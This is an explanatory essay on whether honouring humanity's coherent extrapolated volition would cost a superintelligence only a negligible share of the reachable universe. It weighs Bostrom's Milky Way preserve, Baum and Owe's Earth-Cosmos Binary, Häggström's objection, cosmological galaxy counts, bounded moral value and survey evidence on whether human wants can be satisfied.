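# Would humanity's extrapolated wishes claim far more than Earth?

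## What is the claim that honouring human wishes costs almost nothing?

Writers on the future of artificial intelligence have long asked what a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task, should do with the resources of space. Some think it should bring about whatever is morally best, while others think it should do what humanity wants, or would want after enough thought. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that these aims conflict less than they seem to, because the universe is so large that humans could keep an entire galaxy and leave almost everything else for the morally best use. Later writers have made similar proposals. The reasoning they share, which can be called the small-cost argument, is that an AI could honour human wishes while giving up only a negligible share of the moral value within its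 reach.

The argument works easily for wishes about one's own life, family or planet. But some people want distant galaxies left in their natural state, some want their descendants to spread as far as physics allows, and many would object to suffering wherever it occurred. Setting one galaxy aside does little for these wishes. How much it would take to satisfy them depends partly on how much universe there is to divide.

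### How much of the universe is within reach

The space between clusters of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a signal sent from Earth today, even at the speed of light, can never get beyond a certain distance. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated that the reachable universe, which he calls the "affectable universe", is a sphere centred on Earth with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, measured by where the galaxies are now. It contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. Astronomers can see out to about 46 billion light years, so people could never affect more than about 5 per cent of the galaxies they can observe.

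The sphere loses roughly three galaxies every year, or about one part in five billion of its volume. Speed makes a bigger difference because volume grows with the cube of distance. A civilisation whose ships average a tenth of the speed of light could reach a thousandth as much matter, or roughly 20 million galaxies. These figures all assume the standard cosmological model, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, and Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on it.

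### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known attempt to define "what humanity wants" as an instruction to a machine is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004). It starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done as he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wanted box B all along. To find it, the helper has to imagine what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

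Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies the same idea to everybody and to much harder questions. Yudkowsky asks what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster and better, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up together. The third condition can overturn a present desire. Suppose Fred decides to kill his neighbour Steve out of hatred, but tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. Fred also sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition, because the man Fred wants to become would be horrified by it. A later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, reduces the idealisation to better knowledge, fuller consideration of arguments, and greater self-knowledge and self-control. The AI acts only to the extent that the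 idealised wishes agree. It would stop a rogue machine from turning people into paperclips, because nearly everyone would oppose that, but it would let people choose their own pizza toppings.

CEV is a procedure, so it specifies no outcome until someone runs it. Bostrom lists some results it might produce: a supervising AI, a democratic world government, a personal endowment of resources for each human being, or an AI that finds nobody wants it to act and switches itself off. The definition doesn't confine the resulting wishes to Earth or to the Milky Way.

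### Three goals for a superintelligence

In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom supposes that engineers can give an AI any final goal and asks which one they should choose. He advises against building in a favourite moral theory, because no ethical theory has majority support among philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong, and because people in earlier centuries were confidently wrong about slavery and torture. He prefers goals that describe how to find the right standard and leave much of the search to the AI.

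CEV is his leading example, but he worries that if the AI acts only where the people it consults broadly agree, those people could in effect veto protection for anyone outside the group, such as animals or digital minds. The outcome might then be, in his words, "morally rotten".

His second candidate, moral rightness, tells the AI to do what is morally right and to use its superior intellect to work out what that is. Engineers would no longer have to settle whose wishes count or how much agreement is enough, and the AI would act well even if humanity's considered wishes turned out to be odious. But philosophers have never agreed on what "morally right" means. A more serious difficulty is that the right action might be one that no human would choose and that would be terrible for humans.

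Bostrom tries to soften this demand with his moral permissibility proposal. The AI is to consider only the actions that morality permits it and "take one that humanity's CEV would prefer". As a safeguard, he adds that the AI must shut itself down in a controlled way if part of the instruction has no well-specified meaning, if the AI's makers were radically confused about that meaning, if there are no objective moral truths, or if the makers acted impermissibly in building an AI with such a goal.

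How much the moral permissibility proposal leaves for human wishes to decide depends on which ethical theory is true. Under some theories, any action that respects a few basic constraints is permissible, so the AI could do a great deal of what people want. Other theories permit only the action with the best consequences. Under these, the proposal requires the AI to act just as moral rightness would, and human wishes can do little more than break ties between equally good actions.

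### The Milky Way preserve

Bostrom illustrates the second possibility with hedonistic consequentialism, the theory that an action is right, and permissible, if and only if no other feasible action would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. Suppose the theory is true and the AI knows it. The AI would then look for the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure, which Bostrom calls "hedonium", and convert everything it can reach into it. In *Science AMA series*, a public question-and-answer session, he explains that an AI might make hedonium by building computronium, matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, and using it to run digital minds in states of euphoria. Human bodies and brains are made of usable matter, and simulating an existing human brain is not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so everyone would probably die. People would lose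 more than the rest of an ordinary lifespan, since a friendly superintelligence could have given them far longer and richer lives.

Bostrom then proposes an alternative in which the AI converts everything except a small preserve, "say the Milky Way", which it keeps for humans and other animals. A hundred billion galaxies would still go to pleasure. The Milky Way could hold civilisations that last for billions of years and whose members could develop into something greater than human. Bostrom writes that this would achieve nearly as much good, in fractional terms, as converting everything.

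Bostrom's figure of a hundred billion galaxies is probably too high. Ord puts the number in the reachable universe at 20 billion. Bostrom's figure is closer to estimates for the whole observable universe, such as the 170 billion bright galaxies in *A Map of the Universe*, many of which no ship will ever reach. The argument still holds with Ord's figure, because one galaxy in 20 billion is only 0.000000005 per cent.

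If hedonistic consequentialism is true, keeping the Milky Way as a preserve is impermissible, because an available alternative contains more pleasure. An AI that followed the moral permissibility proposal therefore could not choose it. Bostrom offers the preserve as a departure from strict permissibility that he says he would be inclined to prefer. He accepts that anyone who shares this preference does not always put acting permissibly first, but maintains that such a person can still give morality great weight. He also makes a practical argument for asking less of people. If the morally best plan is so demanding that nobody will carry it out, it may be morally better to promote a near-ideal plan that has a chance of being carried out.

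*Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a later paper by Bostrom and Carl Shulman, considers "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans can. It compares three policies, which give humans all resources, none, or 0.01 per cent, with the rest going to the super-beneficiaries. For a total utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of well-being, the third policy is about 99.99 per cent as good as the second. From an "ordinary human perspective", Shulman and Bostrom suggest, the third may be more than 90 per cent as desirable as humans having everything, because even a ten-thousandth of the wealth that digital minds could create would be many times present wealth.

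The utilitarian's score is arithmetic, whereas the human score is a conjecture about what people want. It is high only if they care mainly about how well they themselves live. The human share in this version is also generous, since a ten-thousandth of Ord's 20 billion galaxies is two million galaxies.

### The Earth-Cosmos Binary

Baum and Owe (2022), two researchers at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, give the fullest defence of such a division in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*. They imagine a genie that will grant humanity one wish. It can rearrange the accessible cosmos in any way physics allows, but it cannot do its own moral reasoning, so humans have to tell it what to aim for. If they ask for the greatest possible moral value, the genie may replace them with something better. Baum and Owe think two strong intuitions conflict here. One is that it seems good to improve whatever can be improved.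 The other is that it seems a terrible loss for humanity to vanish, and unfair to ask people to bring about their own deaths and those of everyone they love.

Baum and Owe propose preserving Earth and some of the space around it for humans and other Earth life, and optimising the rest of the accessible cosmos for moral value. They leave open where the boundary should run, what the optimiser should aim at, and what should happen on Earth. Their proposal does not rest on the claim that humans matter more than other beings, which they firmly reject.

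Baum and Owe's main argument for the division, which they call the moral compromise argument, is that neither side would sacrifice much. The Sun is one of 10^11 to 10^12 stars in the Milky Way, and the Milky Way contains between a trillionth and a billionth of the stars Ord counts as reachable, so even a preserve the size of the whole galaxy would leave almost everything to the optimiser. On the human side, they point out that Earth life has done little beyond the Solar System except send out five interstellar probes and receive some starlight. They grant that the arrangement would stop Earth life from expanding past the boundary and might restrict space missions and astronomy, "but perhaps not to an extreme degree".

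This half of the argument is weaker than the half about stars. The record of five probes shows what people have so far been able and willing to pay for. It is poor evidence of what they would want if they had a genie, and worse evidence of what they would want after the reflection CEV describes. Someone who hopes humanity will one day fill the galaxies would get almost none of what they hope for under the Earth-Cosmos Binary.

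Baum and Owe discuss one wish that covers the whole cosmos, which is to leave it in roughly its natural state. Some environmental philosophers see value in natural processes even where nothing lives. Baum and Owe are sceptical, because a planet full of life seems to them far more valuable than a dead one, and they conclude that improving most of the cosmos would probably outweigh preserving it. Their argument addresses preservation as a moral theory, but an AI trying to honour human wishes would also have to ask how many people want the cosmos left alone. If those people were mistaken about its value, that would not settle the matter unless reflection changed their minds.

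Baum and Owe accept that someone who wants to maximise moral value will find the preserve suboptimal, and they say they cannot definitively refute that person. This concedes more than Bostrom's phrase "nearly as great" might suggest. But they also raise a possibility that Bostrom's example excludes. If preserving what already exists has some value of its own, that value might exceed the gains from optimisation on Earth but fall short of them everywhere else. A preserve would then be part of the moral optimum and would sacrifice no moral value.

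### Häggström's objection

The mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that someone who would spare the Milky Way from being turned into hedonium can claim to take morality very seriously. Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, pictures Bostrom writing the last lines of the superintelligence's code, with a choice between a universe made entirely of hedonium and the same universe with the Milky Way left out. Häggström regards the other galaxies as irrelevant to the choice, because what happens in them is the same either way. In the Milky Way, Bostrom might be choosing 10^24 thriving beings over 10^45 even happier ones. On these illustrative figures, for every being who lives, 10^21 others do not. Häggström thinks this would dwarf every immoral act ever committed on Earth. He suggests that defending the choice on the ground that the loss is a small fraction of the whole may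 be like excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive.

Häggström admits he shares the intuition in favour of the preserve and does not know what he would do. He objects to the description "consistent with placing great weight on morality".

One reply is that most real decisions depend on proportions, even for someone who cares only about totals. Ord notes that waiting a year before setting out into space forfeits three galaxies, but argues that "for most purposes it is the relative scale that matters". A year's delay is worth it if it raises the chance of success by one part in five billion, because success is worth five billion times what the delay forfeits. The same reasoning applies to the preserve. Let *p* be the chance that a plan to convert everything succeeds, *q* the chance that a plan with a preserve succeeds, and *f* the preserve's share of the total value.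 The plan with the preserve has the higher expected value whenever *q*(1 − *f*) is greater than *p*. With *f* at one in 20 billion, *q* needs to exceed *p* by only about one part in 20 billion. A plan that does not kill everyone would surely meet less resistance than one that does, so even the most single-minded hedonist has good reason to offer the preserve.

A similar reply came up in *Superintelligence 24*, an online reading group discussion of the book hosted by KatjaGrace (2015). A commenter called diegocaleiro answered Häggström partly by arguing that people are more likely to build a well-behaved AI if they can expect to keep some of their own galaxy. The commenter also argued that if the universe is infinite, a finite amount of extra good may make no moral difference. Another participant pointed out that this would make every finite action pointless, including murder and rescue.

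The appeal to probabilities does not apply to Häggström's own case, where Bostrom is already at the keyboard and is certain to get whichever world he chooses. A defender must instead argue that proportion matters in itself, and that there is little to object to in giving a value nearly everything it could have had when other values matter too. Whether that is right depends on how one measures the loss. The comparison with murder does not refute this view. A murderer kills someone who exists, whereas the 10^45 beings in Häggström's example do not exist yet, and the all-hedonium option kills people who do. Hedonistic consequentialism gives no weight to that difference, so Häggström has a strong case against a convinced hedonist who keeps the galaxy anyway, but a weaker one against someone who thinks that people already alive have claims of their own.

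### The argument in premises

Both sides of this dispute take it for granted that one galaxy would be enough for humanity. Set out in steps, the small-cost argument runs:

1. The reachable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies.
2. The value of the moral optimum is roughly proportional to the amount of the universe devoted to it.
3. The right measure of what a departure from the moral optimum costs is the share of achievable value it gives up.
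4. **Humanity's extrapolated wishes concern only a small region, such as the Milky Way, and control of that region would satisfy them almost completely. (The premise at issue.)**
5. Therefore a superintelligence could honour those wishes almost completely at the cost of a negligible share of achievable value.

Häggström attacks premise 3. Premise 4 has had less scrutiny, and Bostrom's wording may partly explain why. He sets the Milky Way aside to accommodate "our own needs", but under the moral permissibility proposal the AI is to follow what humanity's CEV would *prefer*. A galaxy can meet any plausible list of human needs, whereas preferences can be about anything. One participant in the reading group, skeptical_lurker, noticed that distance does not resolve some conflicts between preferences. If one group fills its galaxy with lives of noble struggle that contain more suffering than happiness,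 a person who thinks suffering matters most will object from any other galaxy. When Bostrom explains CEV earlier in the same chapter, an example he gives of what humanity would predictably want is that the universe "not be tiled over with paperclips", a wish an AI could not satisfy by keeping the paperclips out of the Milky Way.

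## How should the cost of a wish about the universe be measured?

Whether humanity needs only a small region depends on how much each human wish would take away from the moral optimum, which is the best use of the reachable universe by whatever moral standard is under discussion. How much of the universe a wish covers is a poor guide to that amount, because a wish can apply to every galaxy and take away almost nothing. But a wish confined to a single galaxy can take away half the universe if everyone has the same wish.

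### Local, non-local and expansive wishes

A local wish is about what happens to oneself or in a limited region. Wanting one's knee to stop hurting is a local wish, and so is wanting Earth to keep its oceans for the next billion years. A non-local wish is also about what happens elsewhere, such as the wish that no prisoner in any country be tortured or that no creature in any galaxy suffer.

An expansive wish is better satisfied the more of the universe is used for it. For example, a person might want human descendants to live around as many stars as they can reach. An everyday counterpart is a missionary's wish for as many converts as possible.

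Non-local wishes include every expansive wish, along with many that are not expansive. The wish that nobody face torture, for example, concerns every prison in the world, but it needs no territory of its own and is fully satisfied once torture has stopped. Local wishes can also add up to a large claim. If ten billion people each want a private galaxy, together they claim ten billion galaxies, even though each person cares about only one.

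### Coverage and severity

One way to put a number on the cost is to multiply two fractions. Coverage is the share of the reachable universe that a wish applies to, and severity is the share of moral value lost wherever it applies:

moral loss = coverage × severity

This formula is a simplification made for this report and does not come from the literature. It assumes that all galaxies are equally valuable and that moral value is linear in resources, so twice the resources are always twice as good. In *Better Futures*, an essay series partly written with his fellow philosopher Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) notes that linear views are also "separable", meaning that each parcel of resources contributes to the total independently of the others. So if a wish has different effects in different places, we can multiply once for each place and add the results.

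Bostrom's round figure of a hundred billion galaxies, or 10^11, is too high but makes the arithmetic easy.

| Wish | Coverage | Severity | Moral loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the Milky Way as a preserve | 10^-11 | at most 100% | at most 10^-11 |
| Give each of 10 billion people a galaxy | 10% | at most 100% | at most 10% |
| Allow no suffering anywhere | 100% | 0.1% (illustrative) | 0.1% |
| Leave every other galaxy unsettled | nearly 100% | 100% | nearly everything |
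| Fill space with biological humans and no digital minds | 100% | all but 10^-23 | all but 10^-23 |

The figures for the preserve and the private galaxies are upper limits, because they assume that whatever people do there has no value. By most moral standards, a galaxy full of people living well would have some value.

The severity of 0.1 per cent for the ban on suffering is an invented figure. It represents a universe in which a thousandth of all resources goes to checking minds for suffering and preventing it, and the rest goes to the best use. The true figure might be higher. But if the best use of matter is hedonium, which contains no suffering, the ban excludes almost nothing that the moral optimum would include. A wish can therefore apply everywhere and cost little. On these numbers, the ban on suffering costs a hundredth as much as the private estates, even though it reaches ten times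 as many galaxies.

Wishes about timing can also require giving up little. Suppose people wanted nobody to leave for other galaxies until humanity had thought for a million years about what to do with them. By Ord's calculation, cosmic expansion would carry only 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies out of range in the meantime. A wait of 100 million years would put 2 per cent out of range, and a billion years 20 per cent.

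An innocent-sounding wish can also mean giving up most of the reachable universe. Some people might want every traveller to be able to come home, or at least to send word back. Ord puts the greatest distance from which anything can return at half the radius of the reachable universe. A sphere of that size holds about 2 billion of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, so keeping everyone within it would give up about 90 per cent of them.

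Many wishes that each remove little value could together remove a lot. If a hundred wishes each removed 0.1 per cent of the value left in every galaxy, the combined loss would be 9.5 per cent, and a thousand such wishes would remove 63 per cent. CEV's requirement of agreement would somewhat limit the number of wishes.

### Biological and digital lives

One way to measure the loss from a wish is to count the possible lives it rules out. By that count, a wish for biological humans and no digital minds loses nearly everything, even though it leaves no galaxy empty. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, estimate that probes from Earth could reach between 10^18 and 10^20 stars. They think these stars could support about 10^35 biological human lives over the remaining lifespan of the universe, or about 10^58 digital lives.

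The LessWrong post *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment* reprints a passage from *Superintelligence* that gives the assumptions behind both numbers. For the biological figure, Bostrom assumes that a tenth of the 10^20 stars have a planet that people could live on or could make habitable, which gives 10^19 planets. Each planet holds a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each person lives for a century, which gives 10^16 lives per planet.

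For the digital figure, he imagines surrounding each star with solar collectors to power computers. The computers run detailed simulations of human brains, called emulations, which live happy lives in virtual surroundings. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 8* give the total as at least 10^85 computational operations, enough for 10^58 emulated lives at about 10^27 operations each.

If everyone had to be biological, 10^35 of the 10^58 possible lives would remain, a share of 10^-23. One galaxy out of 10^11 could hold 10^47 digital lives, a trillion times the number of biological humans who could live in all the galaxies together.

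The biological estimate is cautious. Bostrom says that rotating space habitats, which would let people live without planets, could raise it by many orders of magnitude. But even if they multiplied it by a hundred million, biological humans would account for only 10^-15 of the possible lives, and he considers the digital estimate a lower bound too.

A more serious doubt is whether lives are the right thing to count. A commenter on the LessWrong post argues that digital minds might be nearly immortal, easy to copy, or so closely merged that individuals no longer matter much, in which case a count of human-sized lives would mean little. And if emulations have no experiences, a hedonist would lose nothing by forbidding them. The severity of this wish could therefore be almost total or zero, depending on whether emulations are conscious, which is unsettled.

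### Why severity is often high

Coverage can mostly be measured by counting galaxies. Severity depends on how much worse the permitted uses of a galaxy are than the best one, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think the gap is usually enormous. They expect value per unit of resources to follow a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few uses are far better than almost all the others. As an analogy, they cite a survey in which more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If the best use of matter stands out in the same way, a wish that replaces it with something merely pleasant loses most of the possible value.

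They also suggest that the value of a future may be the product, rather than the sum, of factors such as happiness, freedom and diversity. In an example with six factors, five score between 0.87 and 0.99 and the sixth scores 0.03. The average is 0.78, but the product is only about 0.02. Under this model, a wish that lowered only one factor from 1 to 0.03 throughout the universe would have a severity of 97 per cent.

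Both ideas are conjectures. The survey measures remembered intensity, which is weak evidence about what matter could do in a distant galaxy. If either idea is right, though, the cost of a universe-wide wish depends mainly on whether the morally best use of matter already complies with it. If it does, the only cost is enforcement, but if it doesn't, the wish may sacrifice nearly all the value that matter could have produced.

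### How many galaxies there are to share

The share of the universe needed to give each person a galaxy depends heavily on the number of galaxies. Ord started from an estimate of 0.0009 galaxies per cubic million light years, which gives 17.5 billion in the reachable universe, and rounded this to 20 billion to reflect the uncertainty. With 20 billion galaxies, ten billion private ones take up 50 per cent of the total instead of 10 per cent, and with the unrounded figure they take up 57 per cent. The Milky Way preserve's share becomes five times as large but remains negligible. The figures for the ban on suffering and the ban on digital minds do not change, because those wishes apply to the same share of the universe however large it is.

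Ord's total is for something that travels at the speed of light. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg studied slower probes and argued that a civilisation that already spanned the stars would find it relatively simple to launch a project to colonise the whole reachable universe. A LessWrong discussion of their paper, *What are the claims arguments made in Eternity in Six Hours*, lists 4.13 billion reachable galaxies at 99 per cent of the speed of light, 762 million at 80 per cent and 116 million at 50 per cent. None of these totals would give ten billion people a galaxy each, and at half the speed of light about 86 people would have to share one.

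Ord's method would give about 2.5 billion galaxies at half the speed of light, more than twenty times as many. Part of the difference probably arises because Ord assumes that ships stop often and accelerate again, whereas a ship that coasts all the way loses speed as space expands and may cover only half the distance.

Estimates of the number of reachable stars vary even more. Bostrom and colleagues give 10^20 at most, Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* gives about 4 × 10^20, and Ord gives between 10^21 and 10^23. Stars may be a better unit than galaxies for dividing the universe, since galaxies vary widely in size and some people would receive a dwarf galaxy. Suppose everyone got 10^11 stars, about as many as a low estimate for the Milky Way. Ten billion people would need 10^21 stars, which is 1 per cent of Ord's highest figure, all of his lowest, and more than either of the other two estimates.

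Humanity may also have competitors. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) models "grabby" civilisations, which expand quickly in all directions and stop only where they meet one another. If the universe contains many of them, humanity's share ends at its neighbours' borders rather than at the limits set by physics. If that made the share a thousand times smaller than Ord's figure, it would still contain 20 million galaxies, or one for every 500 people.

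Finally, the counts hold only if dark energy, the unknown form of energy behind the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. In *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, Gialamas (2026) found that measurements by the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies, favour a recent fall in that density. He also fitted a model in which the fall continues, and under that model the probability that the universe eventually stops expanding and collapses was 93.8 per cent. That figure depends on his choice of data and starting assumptions, and in the best-fitting version of the model the universe does not collapse. *Probing departures from ΛCDM by late-time datasets* (2025) found only moderate evidence that the density changes, and found the standard model, in which it is constant, statistically robust.

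If the acceleration did fade, the number of reachable galaxies could rise or fall. Ord notes that without accelerating expansion there might be no finite limit on how many galaxies a ship could visit, although most of their matter might have decayed before the ship arrived. If the universe instead collapsed, humanity would have only a limited time to reach other galaxies. In any of these cases, the Milky Way preserve would take a small share of the reachable galaxies unless humanity could reach only a handful. But nobody can yet say with confidence whether a galaxy for everyone would take a tenth of the universe or more than all of it.

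### Counting from the human side

The same multiplication works when the standard is humanity's wishes instead of morality. Coverage is then the share of the universe where a moral requirement overrides what people want, and severity is the share of what they wanted there that they lose.

Suppose again that humanity keeps the Milky Way and the rest of the 10^11 galaxies become hedonium. Preserving the Milky Way reduces the moral value achieved by one part in 10^11. Someone who only wanted a long and happy life in the Milky Way loses nothing. Someone who wanted human descendants in every galaxy, and who values each galaxy equally, gets only 10^-11 of what they wanted. On Bostrom's assumptions, the preserve could still hold 10^24 biological lives, but this person had hoped for 10^35.

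Moral requirements, like wishes, can apply everywhere and still leave room for almost everything else people want. If the only requirement were that nobody suffer, people could settle every galaxy they could reach and give up perhaps a thousandth of what they wanted. The losses become large when the morally required use of each galaxy differs from the one people want. If no use serves both purposes, a galaxy used for one is completely lost to the other. If the AI may do only what is morally best, it must then use every galaxy for the moral purpose, and the loss to an expansive will is total.

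### If moral value has an upper bound

Everything so far has assumed that moral value grows in proportion to resources without limit. Many people find the consequences hard to accept. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people living on Earth or elsewhere in the Solar System. On a linear view, a guarantee of this utopia is far worse than a gamble with a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-perfect future across the reachable universe and extinction otherwise. One way to avoid that conclusion is to hold that moral value is bounded, so that no possible world can contain more than a certain amount of it.

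If the value of the universe has an upper bound, large human claims may reduce it very little. Suppose, for illustration, that *n* galaxies put to the best use have a value of *n*/(*n* + 1). One galaxy then achieves half of the maximum and 99 galaxies achieve 99 per cent. If ten billion people took ten billion of Ord's 20 billion galaxies, the best use of the rest would be worth only about one part in 20 billion less than the best use of them all. On the linear view, it would be worth 50 per cent less. With such a bound, the small-cost argument would hold even for some very greedy wishes.

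MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that many plausible bounded views behave like this. If the bound applies to the value of the entire universe, including the parts beyond human reach, then other civilisations have probably supplied most of the value already. Humanity can add only a small fraction of the total, and over that small range the curve is nearly straight. Each galaxy then adds about as much value as the next, so giving everyone a galaxy again forfeits half of what humanity could contribute.

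The bound could instead apply to the difference that humanity makes, but then it matters how the view combines good things with bad ones. If the bound applies to the good minus the bad, territory matters little, as in the illustration, but small changes can have absurd effects. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a million galaxies of bad things, exactly balanced by enough galaxies of good things. Adding a utopia around a single star would take this future from no better than extinction to most of the way to the best possible future.

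Alternatively, the view might bound the good and the bad separately and then add the two. This seems more natural to them, but it gives suffering enormous weight. If a utopia around one star gets at least halfway to the upper bound on good, then by symmetry one star's worth of bad things gets at least halfway to the bound on bad. The reachable universe has about 10^22 stars, so a future in which one part in 10^22 goes badly loses at least half of its achievable value.

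For human wishes, this reverses the earlier results. Giving up galaxies has almost no cost, but the Milky Way preserve could have an enormous one. The preserve contains at least 10^11 stars, so if one part in 10^11 of what happened there were bad, the bad part would equal a whole star's worth. A preserve in which people were free to live as they do now, with illness, grief and cruelty, would easily exceed this. Multiplying coverage by severity no longer gives the right answer, because a bad region does harm far out of proportion to its size.

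Views that bound the difference humanity makes have another defect, however they combine good and bad. They can prefer one option over a second that is at least as likely to reach any given level of total value and more likely to reach some levels. MacAskill and Moorhouse count this heavily against these views.

A person who is unsure whether value is bounded might average the costs on each view. If the cost of a galaxy for everyone is 50 per cent on a linear view and almost nothing on a bounded one, equal confidence in each would suggest 25 per cent. This average assumes that the best reachable future is equally important on both views. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that astronomers began to realise around the 1920s that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone who averaged this way would have had to respond by giving the unbounded view less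 than a billionth of its former weight, which seems absurd. They tentatively conclude that, among options that are all better than extinction, the unbounded view should carry more weight than the bounded ones, which would move the answer from 25 per cent towards 50.

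## Would people go on wanting more once their needs were met?

Human wants, like moral value, may or may not have an upper bound. If each person's wants are limited, a small region could give everyone nearly all they would ever want, as premise 4 of the small-cost argument requires. If some wants keep growing with what is available, even a whole galaxy would leave them mostly unmet.

A want is resource-satiable if a limited amount of resources satisfies it almost fully, as a few good meals a day satisfy hunger. Other wants are linear in resources, meaning that each extra unit adds as much as the one before. On some views, moral value is linear in this way. Many wants fall between these extremes, where each extra unit adds less than the one before but may always add something.

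### The case that a small share is enough

Bostrom and colleagues argue that superintelligence could make the world so rich that a small fraction of its wealth would almost fully satisfy many values. They imagine paying every person $40,000 a year out of 5 per cent of world output. For 7.6 billion people, this would require an economy 50 to 75 times as large as in 2017, or about six doublings. Over the past century, output per person doubled roughly every 35 years. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that the economy might double every year or even every month once machines match human intelligence.

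Bostrom and colleagues also imagine a planner who cares mostly about giving people the meat they want and only slightly about animals. In a poor society, the planner allows factory farming because it keeps meat cheap. As the society grows richer, the planner eventually discourages it. If the society is rich enough, it hardly matters how much the planner cares about animals, as long as the planner cares a little. They call this slight but reliable generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for a very small positive number. For an extremely rich state, they suggest, giving 0.1 per cent instead of 10 per cent might not matter much, but giving nothing would be a disaster for everyone who could have benefited.

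This reasoning holds only for a value that is resource-satiable, has at least a little support and no direct opposition, and competes with more popular values only for resources. A basic income comes close to meeting these conditions, since the main objection to it is the expense. A ban on digital minds does not, because people who want digital minds would oppose it however rich they were. The wish for human descendants around every star fails because it is not resource-satiable.

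Bostrom and colleagues therefore give a good reason to think that satiable wants would take few resources to meet, but they do not claim that all human wants are satiable. They suggest that typical people's desire for power diminishes quickly as they gain it. They say most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten people's lives. That seems right, but the gamble also carries a 90 per cent chance of losing control of one's own life. Someone could refuse it and still want as much as possible of something else.

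### How much money people say they want

Economics textbooks often treat human wants as unlimited. In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, Bain and Bongiorno (2022) tested this by asking 7,860 people how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life. In 86 per cent of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in some countries most chose $1 million or less. But between 8 and 39 per cent of people, depending on the country, wanted as much as they could get. They tended to be younger, live in cities, and value power, success and independence.

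Some economists replied that earlier work had already shown wants to be insatiable. Richard Easterlin had analysed American surveys from 1975 to 1991 that asked people which of ten goods, such as a second car or a holiday home, they had and which they wanted. He concluded that as people grew richer, they went on wanting about two more goods than they owned. In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Bain describes a reanalysis of the same data that included all the participants and used their actual incomes. It found that richer people had fewer unmet wants and that a substantial proportion of people had none. Only about half wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average.

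These surveys are fairly good evidence that most people would be content with a finite amount of what money buys today. They are weaker evidence about a future in which resources could extend a life by a million years. The largest sum offered in the 33-country study was $100 billion, which couldn't buy a galaxy or a second copy of oneself. The question was also about the respondent's own life, so someone who would be content with $1 million might still want distant planets to be full of happy people.

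A different argument for modest wants starts from the apparent absence of aliens. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2024) cites studies in which people's well-being rises only with the logarithm of their income, so each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. Vallstrom suggests that if returns diminish like this for every advanced society, none may have a good reason to colonise a whole galaxy, which would explain why astronomers see no sign that any has.

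However, a logarithmic curve never levels off. Going from one galaxy to Ord's 20 billion takes about 34 doublings, as many as going from $1,000 to $20 trillion. A person whose well-being followed the curve exactly would still have a lot to gain from the rest of the universe. Vallstrom's explanation also works only if diminishing returns restrain nearly every society that could expand, since a single exception could fill a galaxy. Alternatively, there may be no other societies nearby.

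### Wants that diminish slowly

Even if most of a person's wants can be fully met, the rest may determine what happens to most of the universe. MacAskill and Moorhouse make this argument in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay in the research organisation Forethought's *Better Futures* series. They expect the people who control resources after advanced AI arrives to be millions or even billions of times richer than people today. Such people would quickly buy all the food, comfort and entertainment they cared about. They would then spend any further wealth on whichever of their wants diminished most slowly as they were met.

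Optimists hope that these wants will be altruistic, since saving a second child is as good as saving the first, while a second house adds less to one's life than the first. A person with even a slight wish to do good might then spend nearly everything on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that slowly diminishing wants would take most of the resources, but doubt that such wants would have to be altruistic. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Others might collect galaxies just to own them, or build more and more shrines to themselves.

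The desire for status is especially hard to satisfy. If two rivals each want more galaxy-sized works of art than the other, no quantity will satisfy both. In principle, they could halve their collections, or compete with paintings instead, without changing who ranks higher. But neither gains by cutting back alone, so their contest could consume galaxies that neither wants for any other reason.

A want that diminishes slowly as it is met can also be ideological. A person might want as many people as possible to worship a particular god or live by a particular political creed. This wish is unselfish, but it may have little to do with what is morally best.

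### What billionaires do with their money

The very rich offer a rough test of whether people turn to altruism once they have bought what they want for themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a real return of 5 per cent, this would bring in $800 billion a year without reducing their fortunes. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6 per cent of that income. The wealth-data company Altrata, in its *Billionaire Census 2026*, puts their wealth at $15.1 trillion in 2025. Using that figure would raise the share only to about 6.6 per cent.

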